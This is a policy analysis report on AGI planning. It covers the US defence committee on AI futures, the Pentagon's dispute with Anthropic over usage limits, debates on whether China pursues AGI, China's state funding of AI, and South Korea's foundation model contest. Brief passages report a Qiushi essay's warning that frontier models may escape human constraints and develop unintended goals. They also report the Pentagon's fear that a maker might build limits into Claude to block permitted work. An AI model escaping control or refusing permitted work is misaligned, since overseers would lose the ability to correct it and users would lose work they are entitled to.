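Section 1535 of the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year, which became law in December 2025, appears to be the only provision of US law that plans for AGI by name (U.S. Congress, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025). It required the secretary of defence to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee's co-chairs are the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the country's second most senior military officer. Most of the other members are senior commanders and officials.

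The committee must forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and find ways to defend against its use. It must also write a policy for adopting systems more advanced than any that exist today, including AGI. The policy must cover money, staff and infrastructure, as well as how human commanders could override the AI. The committee's job is to prepare the armed forces for AGI that someone else builds, and it has no duty to build AGI itself.

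Congress did not define AGI in the final act. An earlier version described it as AI with the potential "to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026). The committee will therefore have to choose a definition, which could affect how much time it thinks the Pentagon has.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) reported in *The NDAA* that, up to 30 June, no public material showed that the committee existed or had met. This may mean little, because the act does not require the Pentagon to announce either. The act does require the committee to meet at least every three months and to report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with the unclassified part open to the public. The committee has no staff or budget of its own and ends on 31 December 2027. Basumallik and colleagues worry that busy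 members will send junior officials in their place and treat the report as a formality. They are encouraged that one senator, Jim Banks, wrote to the Pentagon in March to ask for a briefing on its plans.

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth seems to want to move faster than Congress does. In a January 2026 strategy memo, he wrote that "speed wins" and that the Pentagon must accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment" (AI that does not quite do what people intend). A committee that recommended slower adoption would therefore be disagreeing with its own secretary.

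### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept the new wording, but the company refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives this chronology, drawing on the court's opinion. Trump and Hegseth also set a six-month timetable for federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools.

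The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for every lawful purpose, without limits added by a supplier. It also feared that Anthropic could build its limits into the product. Two of the three judges on a federal appeals court in Washington accepted this argument on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model doing work that the Pentagon considered permitted (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). An army has reason to worry about a tool that its maker could change during a conflict.

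Anthropic replies that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without any sign of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the legally required notice and chance to respond, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Its case is strongest on the difference between ending a contract and blacklisting a company. The Pentagon could have bought from someone else, but the label also barred other defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

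Courts have disagreed over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The Pentagon relied on two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled against the government on one of them, finding that it had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI. In September an appeals court upheld the designation under the other, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems for now.

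The ban has not forced Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms. The $200 million contract was worth little more than a day of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and investors still bought its shares in November. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts would have found it much harder to refuse. The government has not cut Anthropic off completely. The Commerce Department has reviewed its models, and Amodei signed the accord at the White House four days after his company lost in court.

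The Pentagon has other suppliers. Its internal AI platform, GenAI.mil, offers models from companies such as Google and xAI. In June Trump ordered defence and intelligence officials to revise their buying rules so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models "from multiple vendors". This makes it easier for the Pentagon to do without any one laboratory, though its position would be weaker if several insisted on the same limits.

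On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on 20 November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the court will agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. If the September decision stands, a defence secretary could use the same law against another American laboratory that refuses the Pentagon's terms.

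## Whether China's government is pursuing AGI

The Pentagon's steering committee has to assess whether America's adversaries are pursuing AGI. China's main plans and speeches on AI are public, but specialists who have read them disagree. Some think AGI is central to Beijing's policy, while others think officials mainly want factories, hospitals and government offices to use AI. Part of the dispute is about the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or AI with many uses. The translation "general AI" leaves both meanings open.

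### What Chinese leaders have written and said

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, an October 2025 study from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, reports that the plan's research topics include mathematical models and theory for general AI. In October 2018 Xi Jinping held a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership. He urged scientists to enter the field's "uncharted zones" and described AI as a way to win the global competition in technology, but he did not use the term general AI.

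The term "general AI" came back in 2023. In April a Politburo meeting told officials to pay attention to developing general AI and to guard against the risks. In May the city of Beijing published measures with the term in their title. The city planned to pool computing power from several cloud providers, open up training data and fund research on large models. It also wanted researchers to explore "new paths" to general AI through robots and brain-inspired systems, and to apply general AI in medicine, finance and self-driving cars.

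Xi held another Politburo session on AI in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released its R1 model. He told colleagues to "win the advantage" in AI and called for software and hardware that China could control. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, considers this a tacit endorsement of AGI. *China's AI Strategy*, published by AEI, another Washington think tank, argues that Chinese policymakers care far more about using AI on a large scale in the near term than about AGI.

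In August 2025 the State Council issued its opinions on "AI Plus", a programme to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its numerical targets are for adoption. Use of new AI devices and agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) should exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035 China should have become an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society". The opinions support foundation models in science but do not mention general AI.

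The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which the legislature approved in March, mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous plan. The count is Martin Chorzempa's, from *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a DigiChina forum of China specialists. The Chinese text, the National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026), includes one clause about exploring development paths for general AI. A box on brain science also mentions a "brain-inspired general intelligence system". The box on AI research covers chips, software, model design, algorithms and safety, but not general AI.

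General AI is also missing from the government's shorter-term priorities. Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, notes that the government's 2026 annual work report does not mention AGI. In July an official of the national planning agency set out five lines of AI work for the plan period, according to the business news outlet Yicai (2026), and none of them was general AI. In November the agency told the state broadcaster CCTV (2026) that practical use should drive technical innovation, starting with jobs such as mining, work at heights and disaster rescue.

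### The *Qiushi* essay on loss of control

On 16 November 2026 the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, an essay signed Qing Yuan. The essay says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It warns that in an "intelligence explosion", when AI quickly makes itself more capable, AI might develop goals that people did not intend and could even threaten human survival. The journal repeated the warning on its website on 27 November, in a shorter article drawn from the essay.

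The warning is one sentence in a long essay, and follows passages on faked recordings of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan suggests better tools for detecting risks, laws, monitoring, emergency plans and international cooperation, beginning with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief. The essay also attacks unilateral export controls, so it is partly a diplomatic argument against American policy. It does not propose slowing AI development. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), an opinion article in the state-run English-language press, had gone further in February by arguing that it was better "to slow down a bit" and make superintelligence safe first.

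The essay weakens the common argument that Chinese officials regard AGI as a Silicon Valley fantasy, because a party journal would be unlikely to publish a warning about an intelligence explosion if its editors thought one impossible. But the warning is poor evidence that China has a programme to build AGI, and Qing Yuan never uses the term "general AI".

### One clause, two translations

Translated word for word, the clause in the five-year plan reads "explore general AI development paths". Xinhua, the state news agency, gave an English version in *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). Other versions appear in Euclera's commercial translation, *15th Five Year Plan*, in Costigan, and in the consultancy Trivium China's commentary, *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*.

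| Translator | English version |
|---|---|
| Xinhua | "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence" |
| Trivium China | "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" |
| Euclera | "exploring pathways towards general AI" |
| Costigan, in DigiChina | "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI" |

The context gives some support to the reading "AGI". The clause ends a sentence that encourages work in several research directions: AI that combines text, images and sound; agents; swarms; and "embodied" AI, which acts in the physical world through robots and other machines. Chinese firms also already sell general-purpose models, so officials would hardly need to explore paths to them.

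But in the next sentence the planners promise to develop *tongyong* large models alongside models for particular industries, and there the word plainly means general-purpose. If it means the same in the clause before, the planners want to find good ways of developing AI that serves many purposes. The Chinese can be read this way because it has no word for "towards".

Other official sources use "general AI" in both senses. In January a commentator for the *People's Daily* (2026), the party's newspaper, discussed it alongside superintelligence, which suggests the stronger meaning. CCID (2025), a state research institute, applied the term to the existing market for large language models, and its report has a section on that industry's "development path". In the newsletter High Capacity, the China specialist Kyle Chan finds that Beijing's 2023 measures use "general AI" and "AI" almost interchangeably.

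"AGI" is probably the better translation in the five-year plan, since Xinhua chose it and the box on brain science applies *tongyong* to intelligence itself. But the plan commits China only to exploring it. The plan promises "extraordinary measures" and decisive breakthroughs for computer chips, and sets a target of 500,000 new base stations for mobile networks. Its clause on general AI has no numerical target, deadline or responsible agency. Trivium China suggests that "explore" may reflect doubt that ever larger models are the only route, or reluctance to tie national strategy to a disputed concept.

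The ambiguity also explains some claims that seem to contradict each other. Trivium China calls the clause the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, although the 2017 plan contains the same Chinese term. The Jamestown Foundation quotes that term from the 2017 plan but later writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of naming AGI. In an online discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, one participant pointed out that the term was nearly a decade old. Another replied that a five-year plan matters more because officials' promotions usually depend on its priorities.

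### The case that AGI is central

The Jamestown Foundation makes the boldest claim, that AGI is a "top-priority project" for the party. It argues that frontier research and wide use of AI are inseparable parts of one strategy, in which wide use brings in money and political support and research could eventually give China an AGI of its own. On this view, AI Plus is part of the pursuit of AGI, even though the State Council's opinions never mention AGI.

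The study argued that AGI was becoming an explicit aim, and the new clause in the five-year plan, which came out five months later, fits that argument. The study also found several local governments using the term in contests, research programmes and subsidies.

The Jamestown Foundation study has weaker evidence from the central government. At an industry ministry meeting in June 2025, officials called for coordinated planning of "general large models and industry-specific large models", and the foundation concludes that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy. But "general" here means general-purpose, as it does in the five-year plan's sentence about the same two kinds of model. The foundation also treats Xi's remarks about frontier science as evidence that China is pursuing AGI. If mentioning frontier research, agents or large models counted as pursuing AGI, almost any serious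 AI policy would qualify.

### The case that adoption comes first

Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*). He thinks they want to use AI to improve a wide range of industries and services. He sees several races, for efficient models, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines, rather than a single race to AGI. He also sees a drive to make chips in China, which he compares to the Manhattan Project.

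The AI Plus targets fit this reading well, and local officials are copying them. Chongqing's city government (2026) adopted its own AI plan in July with the same target of more than 90 per cent use of new AI devices and agents by 2030. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* also says that long-term development comes first, and reports no signs of major investment in a Manhattan-type project for AGI.

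ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents a debate between someone who believes China is racing to AGI and a sceptic. ChinaTalk judged the sceptic's case stronger, especially on government policy, because there was no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon. It acknowledged that DeepSeek's success had led to more high-level meetings and promises of investment, but much of the resulting activity went into adding DeepSeek's models to existing products, including air conditioners.

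Chan's denial is still too absolute. A month before he testified, the legislature had approved a plan with a clause on general AI, which sets an aim, even if a modest one. Chan attributes China's focus partly to shortages of chips and capital. But a government that wanted AGI and couldn't get enough advanced chips would also back efficient models, wide use and a domestic chip industry. Beijing's behaviour under export controls may therefore reveal little about what it would do without them.

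### Both at once, or a changing mixture

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks that China is pursuing AI adoption and AGI at the same time. It also argues that the state backs several technical routes to AGI, including large language models, brain-inspired AI, systems that connect brains to computers, and embodied AI. Supporters of embodied AI believe that a machine can learn things from the physical world that it could not learn from text alone.

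This explains some features of the five-year plan better than the first two readings do. The plan refers to "paths" in the plural, lists embodied AI and swarms just before general AI, and puts a brain-inspired system in a different chapter. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes how a whole city could support one of these paths by exposing AI to real-world problems it can learn from.

The same project can support opposite conclusions. Chan sees a robot on a car assembly line as AI adoption, but CSET may see it as a step towards AGI. The scientists' intentions do not establish what the ministry paying for the robot wants. According to American Affairs, an American policy journal, advocates of embodied AI tend to doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. But according to the journal, the most influential view in Chinese policy is that AI is a general-purpose technology, much like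 electricity.

In August 2026 CNAS considered four interpretations of China's intentions and concluded that the truth was probably a messy and changing mixture of all four. It found that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" it is in Silicon Valley, and might never become one. The documents are consistent with that rise in priority. Xi did not mention general AI in 2018, a city made it policy in 2023, and the national plan included a clause on it in 2026. However, the conclusion that all four interpretations are partly right is hard to disprove, because almost any new document would fit it.

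The documents best support a cautious version of CSET's reading, which is close to CNAS's. The government's main aim is AI adoption. General AI is a real but minor research aim that has become more visible since 2023, far from the top priority the Jamestown Foundation describes.

### Lu Chuanying's account

Lu Chuanying, a researcher at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, compares the American and Chinese approaches in *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). He describes an American "model-centric path", on which a few large firms try to reach AGI by building ever better models. China, in his account, follows a "general-purpose infrastructure path". It builds computing networks and data systems, opens up settings for using AI, and lets general abilities spread and accumulate through the economy. On this path, AGI is a basic capability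 for national development, and there is no single point at which it is achieved.

Lu thinks the American path offers faster breakthroughs but could leave the country stuck with one technical approach. He considers the Chinese path steadier, but says it takes more resources to coordinate and makes the timing of breakthroughs hard to predict. His comparison is more balanced than most, though he presents the Chinese path as a deliberate choice, while Chan explains it partly by a lack of chips.

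Lu also says that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. He published this in June, three months after Xinhua used the English phrase "artificial general intelligence" for the clause in the plan. His statement can be true only if the Chinese term means general-purpose AI, or if a promise to explore AGI does not count as using the concept. Yet he dates American groundwork for AGI to a 2016 White House report and counts the Genesis Mission as part of that groundwork. Lu finds AGI in American policies that do not name it, much as the Jamestown Foundation does with Chinese ones.

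### What evidence would decide the question

A separate budget line for training general models would be better evidence that China's government is pursuing AGI, especially if it were large compared with spending on AI Plus. More speeches about the frontier would add little. China has had a national key laboratory with general AI in its title since 2023, according to a brochure from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, but the name is not enough evidence because a laboratory with that name could have a modest budget.

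How the government allocates computing power may be the clearest test. In the five-year plan it promises only to study whether to build very large AI computing clusters. If it builds them, reserving them for one or two teams training the largest possible general models would support the Jamestown Foundation's view, while renting the chips to thousands of small firms would support Chan's. The government currently seems to lean towards the second use, since the plan also aims to cut computing costs for smaller companies. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China describes the planned national computing network as a way to make fuller use of existing data centres.

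Targets for officials would also be informative. The plan includes a system for evaluating what models can do. If local leaders had to ensure that models reached a set level of general ability by a set date, as they now have to raise the use of agents, AGI would have become a working goal. A mention of AGI in the next annual work report would be a smaller sign of the same change.

Secrecy limits all these tests. CSET's earlier study *China's Cognitive AI Research* warned that the United States and its allies could not gather enough detail about Chinese programmes to make sound decisions. The lack of a public budget line is therefore weaker evidence against an AGI programme in China than it would be in the United States. A crash programme on the American scale would be hard to hide completely, because it would need enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity. A smaller effort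 to reach AGI by a different route, such as the brain-inspired research that CSET describes, could go unnoticed for much longer.

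## How China divides the work among ministries, cities and firms

Chinese ministries set targets and write rules, but none runs a project to train the country's best general model. Cities compete for AI companies with subsidies, computing power and research institutes. State funds buy shares in promising firms, and the firms, most of them private, train the models. A policy therefore passes through several organisations with their own interests before it affects a model.

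### From a central target to a trained model

The push for Chinese-made technology is an example of this division of work. The five-year plan calls for AI hardware and software that China controls. In the DigiChina forum, Charles Sun of Yale describes the incentives that support this aim. The finance ministry has proposed that officials discount domestic products by 20 per cent when comparing bids, so they would treat a Chinese system priced at 100 million yuan as if it cost 80 million. Energy subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. Provinces and cities also offer their own incentives.

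Zhipu, a Beijing developer, adapted its GLM models to chips from Huawei and Cambricon before the plan was final. It did so because, according to Sun, firms that want large public-sector contracts now need to support Chinese hardware. No ministry told Zhipu which model to train. Sun thinks firms move early because the rewards come soon and they lose a lot if they misread the government's direction.

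The central government controls the release of AI services most tightly. Since 2023 companies have had to register most generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before offering them to the public. The central government also sets procurement rules and is taking back control over where data centres go. Cities control land, local subsidies and a large share of state investment money. Firms decide how to design their models, whom to hire and how to use their computing time. Ben Murphy of CSET notes in the same forum that the five-year plan would give leading companies even more freedom, including a choice of technical route and partners in state-funded projects.

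### What cities offer

Local governments use contests to find companies and persuade them to move. In December 2023 more than 300 teams entered a general AI competition in Wuhu, a city in the eastern province of Anhui. Some winners could receive provincial subsidies worth millions of dollars if they set up their projects locally, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Days earlier Ulanqab, a data-centre hub in Inner Mongolia, had held a contest for more than 120 companies. In April 2025 Shanghai was more selective and asked for work in five branches of general AI, including robots, scientific research and brain-inspired systems.

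Cities also issue computing vouchers. A company rents computing time from an approved supplier, and the city pays part of the bill. In July 2025 Shanghai announced vouchers worth 600 million yuan for computing, 300 million for the use of models and 100 million for training data, or about $140 million in all. Split among many firms, this money can help a start-up adapt an existing model but would not cover the cost of training a frontier model.

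Many cities then set up investment funds, often for the same few technologies. In one week of June 2026, National Business Daily's weekly column on industry funds reported two 1 billion yuan funds in Wuhan, one for AI and humanoid robots and the other for chips, AI and robots, as well as a municipal AI fund in Xiamen (Yao, 2026). In November the column reported another fund for AI and robots from state companies in Hubei, the province around Wuhan. A provincial fund for humanoid robots had invested in both the new Hubei fund and Wuhan's fund for AI and humanoid robots.

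Some of this duplication may be useful, because nobody yet knows which robot designs will work, but some of it comes from budget rules. Local governments have long had to spend their public research money in their own province, as Jin (2026) explains in an article on technology funding in the Yangtze Delta. A province that wants a robot industry therefore has a reason to start one at home, even if there is a better team in another province.

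### Data centres without customers

Duplication has been more expensive in data centres. Kendra Schaefer writes in the DigiChina forum that local governments raced to build them to meet targets for going digital, often without checking the power supply, the sites' suitability for AI, or demand for the capacity.

State-owned firms and government agencies made the problem worse by running their own machines. Schaefer cites cloud use of about 28 per cent in China and roughly 60 per cent in the United States. These figures measure how far organisations have moved to shared cloud services, not how much data-centre capacity is in use. The low Chinese rate helps explain why scarce AI chips are scattered among many small sites.

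The central government now wants to approve new data centres more carefully and to fill spare capacity through its planned national computing network. The network should help companies that run finished models, since they can divide customers' requests among many places. It will help less with training a frontier model, which usually needs thousands of similar chips in one cluster with very fast connections between them, rather than spare chips of different types spread across several cities.

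### What the state-backed institutes are for

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) has the most explicit AGI mission of the state-backed institutes. According to the Jamestown Foundation, its task is to build "general intelligent agents" with the core mental abilities of a person. BIGAI opened in 2020 with support from the Beijing city government and the ministries of science and education. It works with Peking and Tsinghua universities. Its founder and director, Zhu Songchun, is a computer vision expert who returned to China from the University of California, Los Angeles.

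Zhu doubts that large language models will lead to general intelligence, because they learn patterns from vast amounts of text but lack goals of their own and a person's grasp of cause and effect. He wants an agent that can learn many tasks from little data. In 2024 BIGAI presented Tong Tong, a simulated small child who moves around a virtual home and can decide without instructions to wipe up spilled milk. Tong Tong is a research demonstration and does not compete with commercial models. For the government, BIGAI is partly a backup in case making language models larger stops improving them.

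The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a separate non-profit institute founded in 2018, also has support from the city and the science ministry. It has done more than BIGAI to help China build language models. In 2021 it released WuDao 2.0, then one of the world's largest models. It now publishes open models, data and software that helps developers use different makes of chip. It has also trained people for private firms. Tang Jie, who led WuDao, co-founded Zhipu, and Yang Zhilin, who also worked on WuDao, later founded Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models.

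Shanghai AI Laboratory, which opened in 2020, trains the open-weight Intern models, some of them for scientific work. It also runs OpenCompass, a widely used set of model tests, and studies AI safety. The laboratory gives Shanghai its own public research centre, much as BIGAI and BAAI do for Beijing.

Policymakers would like to see more moves like those of BAAI staff to start-ups. Murphy writes that state universities and institutes produce a far larger share of breakthroughs in China than in the US, while the companies that could turn them into products work separately. He takes the five-year plan's greater emphasis on companies as a tacit admission that the problem is getting worse. The plan proposes sharing more data from state-funded projects with firms but does not specify who would choose the firms.

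### The main state funds

State funds in China invest on behalf of the central government, local governments, state-owned companies or a mixture of these. The table lists funds that can invest in AI, but only the National AI Industry Investment Fund is reserved for AI. At November's exchange rate, 10 billion yuan is about $1.5 billion.

| Fund | Whose money | Size | Term | Known progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
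| National AI Industry Investment Fund | Central, through a national chip fund | 60 billion yuan | 13 years | About 5.4 billion yuan traced by October 2026 |
| National Venture Capital Guidance Fund | Central, from special government bonds, with other investors at lower levels | 100 billion yuan from the centre | 20 years | Yangtze Delta branch had decided on 5.6 billion yuan by the end of October |
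| China Internet Investment Fund | Founded by the internet regulator and the finance ministry | 100 billion yuan planned, 30.1 billion paid in | Not stated | 100 companies, at least 36 of them in AI |
| China Mobile's supply-chain fund | State-owned telephone company | 26 billion yuan | Not stated | 58 investments, about 43 in AI, quantum technology or robots |
| Social security technology funds | Pension reserve, local state companies and state banks | 190 billion yuan in first phases | Not stated | Active in seven provinces and cities |
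| Beijing state-company fund | City-owned companies and one district | 22 billion yuan | 15 years | Registered in June 2026 |

The figures for the AI, internet and China Mobile funds come from Sina's comparison of the AI investments of three state funds (2026), which reproduces an investment blog. Its total for the AI fund combines company registers and news reports, and may miss undisclosed payments. The figures for the venture fund come from Jin, and those for the Beijing fund come from Yao. The figures for the social security funds come from Yao's article on the pension reserve's investments.

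Adding these sums together would be misleading. The AI fund's 60 billion yuan came from the third national chip fund, so a total that included both would count it twice. In Sichuan, the province's social security fund supplied 98.84 per cent of a new 2.5 billion yuan fund, which will itself invest in other funds. According to Yao's account of a report by the research firm CVInfo, the largest figure, 16.8 trillion yuan, is the combined planned size of more than 16,000 funds that state bodies manage or dominate across all industries, not just AI.

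Headline figures can also combine central government money with money that officials hope to attract. Chan puts the venture fund at $138 billion, but the central government is contributing 100 billion yuan, or about $15 billion. Most of the rest would have to come from other investors in its regional funds and in the smaller funds below them. Investing through these three levels is slow. By the end of October, the 55.1 billion yuan Yangtze Delta branch had given initial approval to projects worth 18.5 billion yuan, but had made final decisions on less than a third of that.

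State-owned banks also provide money. Paul Triolo writes in the DigiChina forum that some of the largest aim to increase lending to technology companies by around 30 per cent. Loans suit a firm that sells chips or robots better than a young laboratory, which may have no income to repay them.

### Why state investors are cautious

The national AI fund has been slow to invest. An industry ministry official told reporters in October that it had backed a number of good projects, but did not name them. Caixin's report on the briefing (2026) found three direct investments that the fund or the companies had disclosed: DeepSeek, Moonshot and Kling AI, the video-model business of the app company Kuaishou. All three were already well known. The fund paid about 980 million yuan for its stake in DeepSeek, which Sina puts at 0.28 per cent, and 1.4 billion yuan for about 1.14 per cent of Kling. Stakes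 this small give the fund very little say in how a firm is run.

Managers of public money have good reason to be this cautious, because they may have to explain a loss to auditors and superiors but gain much less than a private investor from a great success. Yao reports that state funds tend to prefer companies with advanced technology, high certainty and a place in national strategy. A laboratory attempting AGI can offer the technology and the strategic role, but not the certainty. State funds also get their money back slowly. They have sold their stakes in only about 26 to 30 per cent of the companies they invested in directly between 2018 and 2020.

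Some governments are changing the rules. Yao's November column reports that a new 1 billion yuan fund in Fujian province is allowed to lose up to 80 per cent of its money on very young companies, and that officials will judge its results as a whole over 15 years. That would let a manager back four companies that fail for every one that succeeds. It is too early to know whether officials will forgive the failures, and the fund is too small to support a frontier laboratory.

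The number of direct investments state funds made in AI rose by 155.9 per cent in the first three quarters of 2026, making AI their second most popular industry after semiconductors. The increase doesn't show that the funds are taking more risk, since many may be investing in firms that others have already tested.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek developed outside this system. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 and funded it through High-Flyer, his hedge fund, which had already bought AI chips for use in trading. He wanted from the start to build AGI, and took no outside money for almost three years.

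That changed in June 2026, when DeepSeek raised around 50 billion yuan, including about 20 billion from Liang himself, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). His large share of the round was meant to keep him in control. He told investors that the company was interested only in work that would "enhance the intelligence" of its models. Jiang's source valued the company at about 400 billion yuan after the round, but Caixin's figure of 350 billion is more likely to be right because it matches the price the national AI fund paid for its stake.

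A second round followed in the autumn. DeepSeek has not announced the amount, but earlier reports put it at about 105.5 billion yuan, and company records imply that DeepSeek is worth 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. The new investors together hold 17.3 per cent of the company. The internet company Tencent and funds backed by the battery maker CATL each supplied about 9.6 per cent of the money. State-owned China Mobile and a unit of the state-backed broker Citic Securities each supplied about 7.7 per cent, and China Telecom, also state-owned, took part.

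The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* emphasises that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part. If the reported total is right, China Mobile alone paid about 8 billion yuan, more than all the spending that Sina could trace to the national AI fund, but got only about 1.3 per cent of DeepSeek. The two rounds raised roughly 155 billion yuan, more than two and a half times the size of the AI fund, and much of it was private money.

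State shareholders could still matter in other ways. China Mobile owns data centres and has a vast number of customers, so DeepSeek may want its help. A private company in China also has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the state, whoever owns its shares. But the government did not create DeepSeek, and its known investments in the company came after DeepSeek was famous.

### Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax

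Alibaba, an online shopping and cloud computing group, can fund AI from its other businesses. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. The Jamestown Foundation treats his statement as a sign of how the party-state sees AGI. The statement is much better evidence of Alibaba's own ambitions, since Wu runs a company with shareholders and does not speak for the government.

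According to Chan, Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. The four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend an average of about $160 billion each in 2026. Alibaba has a commercial reason to spend on AI even if superintelligence never arrives, because its models bring customers to its cloud service. It also designs its own AI chips and, according to Sun, has shipped hundreds of thousands of them.

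Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax have no such parent company. Moonshot raised more than $3.5 billion in its latest round, which valued it at $35 billion. Sina reports that the national AI fund led the round, but Caixin lists it only as a participant. Zhipu and MiniMax sold shares in Hong Kong early in 2026, and in mid-June the market valued Zhipu at $95 billion and MiniMax at $17.7 billion. A high share price lets a company raise more money for computing when it sells new shares, but if investors lose interest, the company may have to cut its research just when a rival is spending more.

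Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Liang and Wu as exceptions in an industry that talks less about AGI than the American one. But investors seem to like the term. Unisound, a speech-recognition company with money from the China Internet Investment Fund, became known as the Hong Kong exchange's first "AGI stock" when it listed there in 2025.

### Compared with private laboratories left to themselves

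China's arrangement is probably better at supporting research that would struggle to find private investors. BIGAI can spend a decade on a simulated child, which would be hard for a laboratory that has to raise money every year or two. Some of the state funds can wait 13 to 20 years for a return. Public bodies can also be early customers, giving developers income and experience while their products are still imperfect.

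Lu argues that the state's role is to make long, uncertain research possible while leaving the choice of technology to the market. He thinks this leaves room for several routes to general AI. The three institutes support his argument, but the subsidies are less clear evidence for it. If public contracts favour the same chips everywhere, and cities from Wuhan to Xiamen fund the same kinds of robot, many organisations end up making the same bet. Sun asks what will happen if the subsidised bets turn out to be technically unsound.

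The arrangement is worse at concentrating money and chips on one team early. An American laboratory with a persuasive founder can raise billions before it has a product, and investors who misjudge it lose their own money. In China, local governments have spread computing power over too many sites, and state funds have mostly waited for proof before investing. The funds' caution protects the public from some expensive failures, but it means a Chinese founder with an unproven plan for AGI needs a patient private backer. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, had one only because he owned a hedge fund.

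## South Korea's elimination contest and its frontier model project

Unlike China's state funds, South Korea's science ministry backed laboratories before they had proved themselves. In 2025 it set up a contest in which five teams would build foundation models with public support, with the weakest dropping out about every six months. Within a year the ministry decided that the contest would not bring the country close enough to the frontier. It now plans a separate project with about ten times as much public money.

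### The rules

The ministry announced the Independent AI Foundation Model project in June 2025. It wanted a model that would make the country's AI fully sovereign, and the model had to reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. Lee Na-yeon (2026) explains in ZDNet Korea that the comparison is with models from the previous six months, so the target rises whenever a better model comes out.

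Fifteen groups applied, and in August 2025 the ministry chose five: Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. It planned to eliminate one group at a time until two remained, and to support those two through 2027.

*Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026), a SemiAnalysis report, describes what the teams received. For the first round, the government rented computing power from SK Telecom and Naver, equal to about 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and divided it among the other three teams. It spent about $45 million on data for all five teams, mostly Korean books, news articles and broadcasts. Each team also got about $2 million to buy data of its own and an offer of about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, which only Upstage accepted.

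In each round a team could earn 40 points from benchmarks, 35 from outside experts and 25 from people who tried the model.

### The first round

The ministry published the first results in January 2026. LG AI Research ranked first in all three parts, scoring 90.2 points against an average of 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. Ten experts had read the teams' technical reports and training logs, and 49 specialist users, including start-up founders, had tried websites built on the models. NC AI came last and left the contest as planned.

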